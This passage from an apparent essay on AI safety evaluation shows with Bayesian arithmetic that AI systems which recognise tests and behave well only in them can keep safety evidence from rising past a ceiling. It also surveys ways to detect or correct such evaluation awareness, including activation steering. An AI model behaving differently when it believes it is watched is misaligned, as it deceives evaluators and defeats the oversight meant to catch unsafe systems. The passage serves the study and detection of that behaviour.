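Agreement among the metrics cannot rule out any of these causes, because a shared cause predicts agreement too. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% probability to a system being safe, 40% to its being unsafe and behaving the same in tests as elsewhere, and 10% to its being unsafe but careful whenever it recognises a test. A safe system passes each safety test with probability 0.9, and so does the unsafe system that recognises tests. The other unsafe system passes with probability 0.2. Given which kind of system it is, the tests are independent. After one pass, the probability that the system is safe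 is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.4\times0.2+0.1\times0.9} = 73\%.$$

After five passes the probability is 83%, and more passes cannot raise it further. The tests eliminate the system that behaves the same everywhere, but the odds between the other two stay at five to one. An evaluator who left recognition out of the model and started at 50% would report over 99.9% after five passes.

The correlations between runs also can't reveal a cause that affects every run of the system equally, because such a cause shifts the averages and leaves the correlations unchanged. A joint model's estimates of the system's true scores would therefore include the shift. To detect it, the evaluator has to change the suspected cause by running the same tasks under a second harness, writing new tasks after the system's training has ended, or comparing the test results with records of ordinary use.

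Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activations to correct for changes in its behaviour when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used such adjustments to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises results from Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that such adjustments changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, from one model to another. The correction therefore has to be measured separately for each system.
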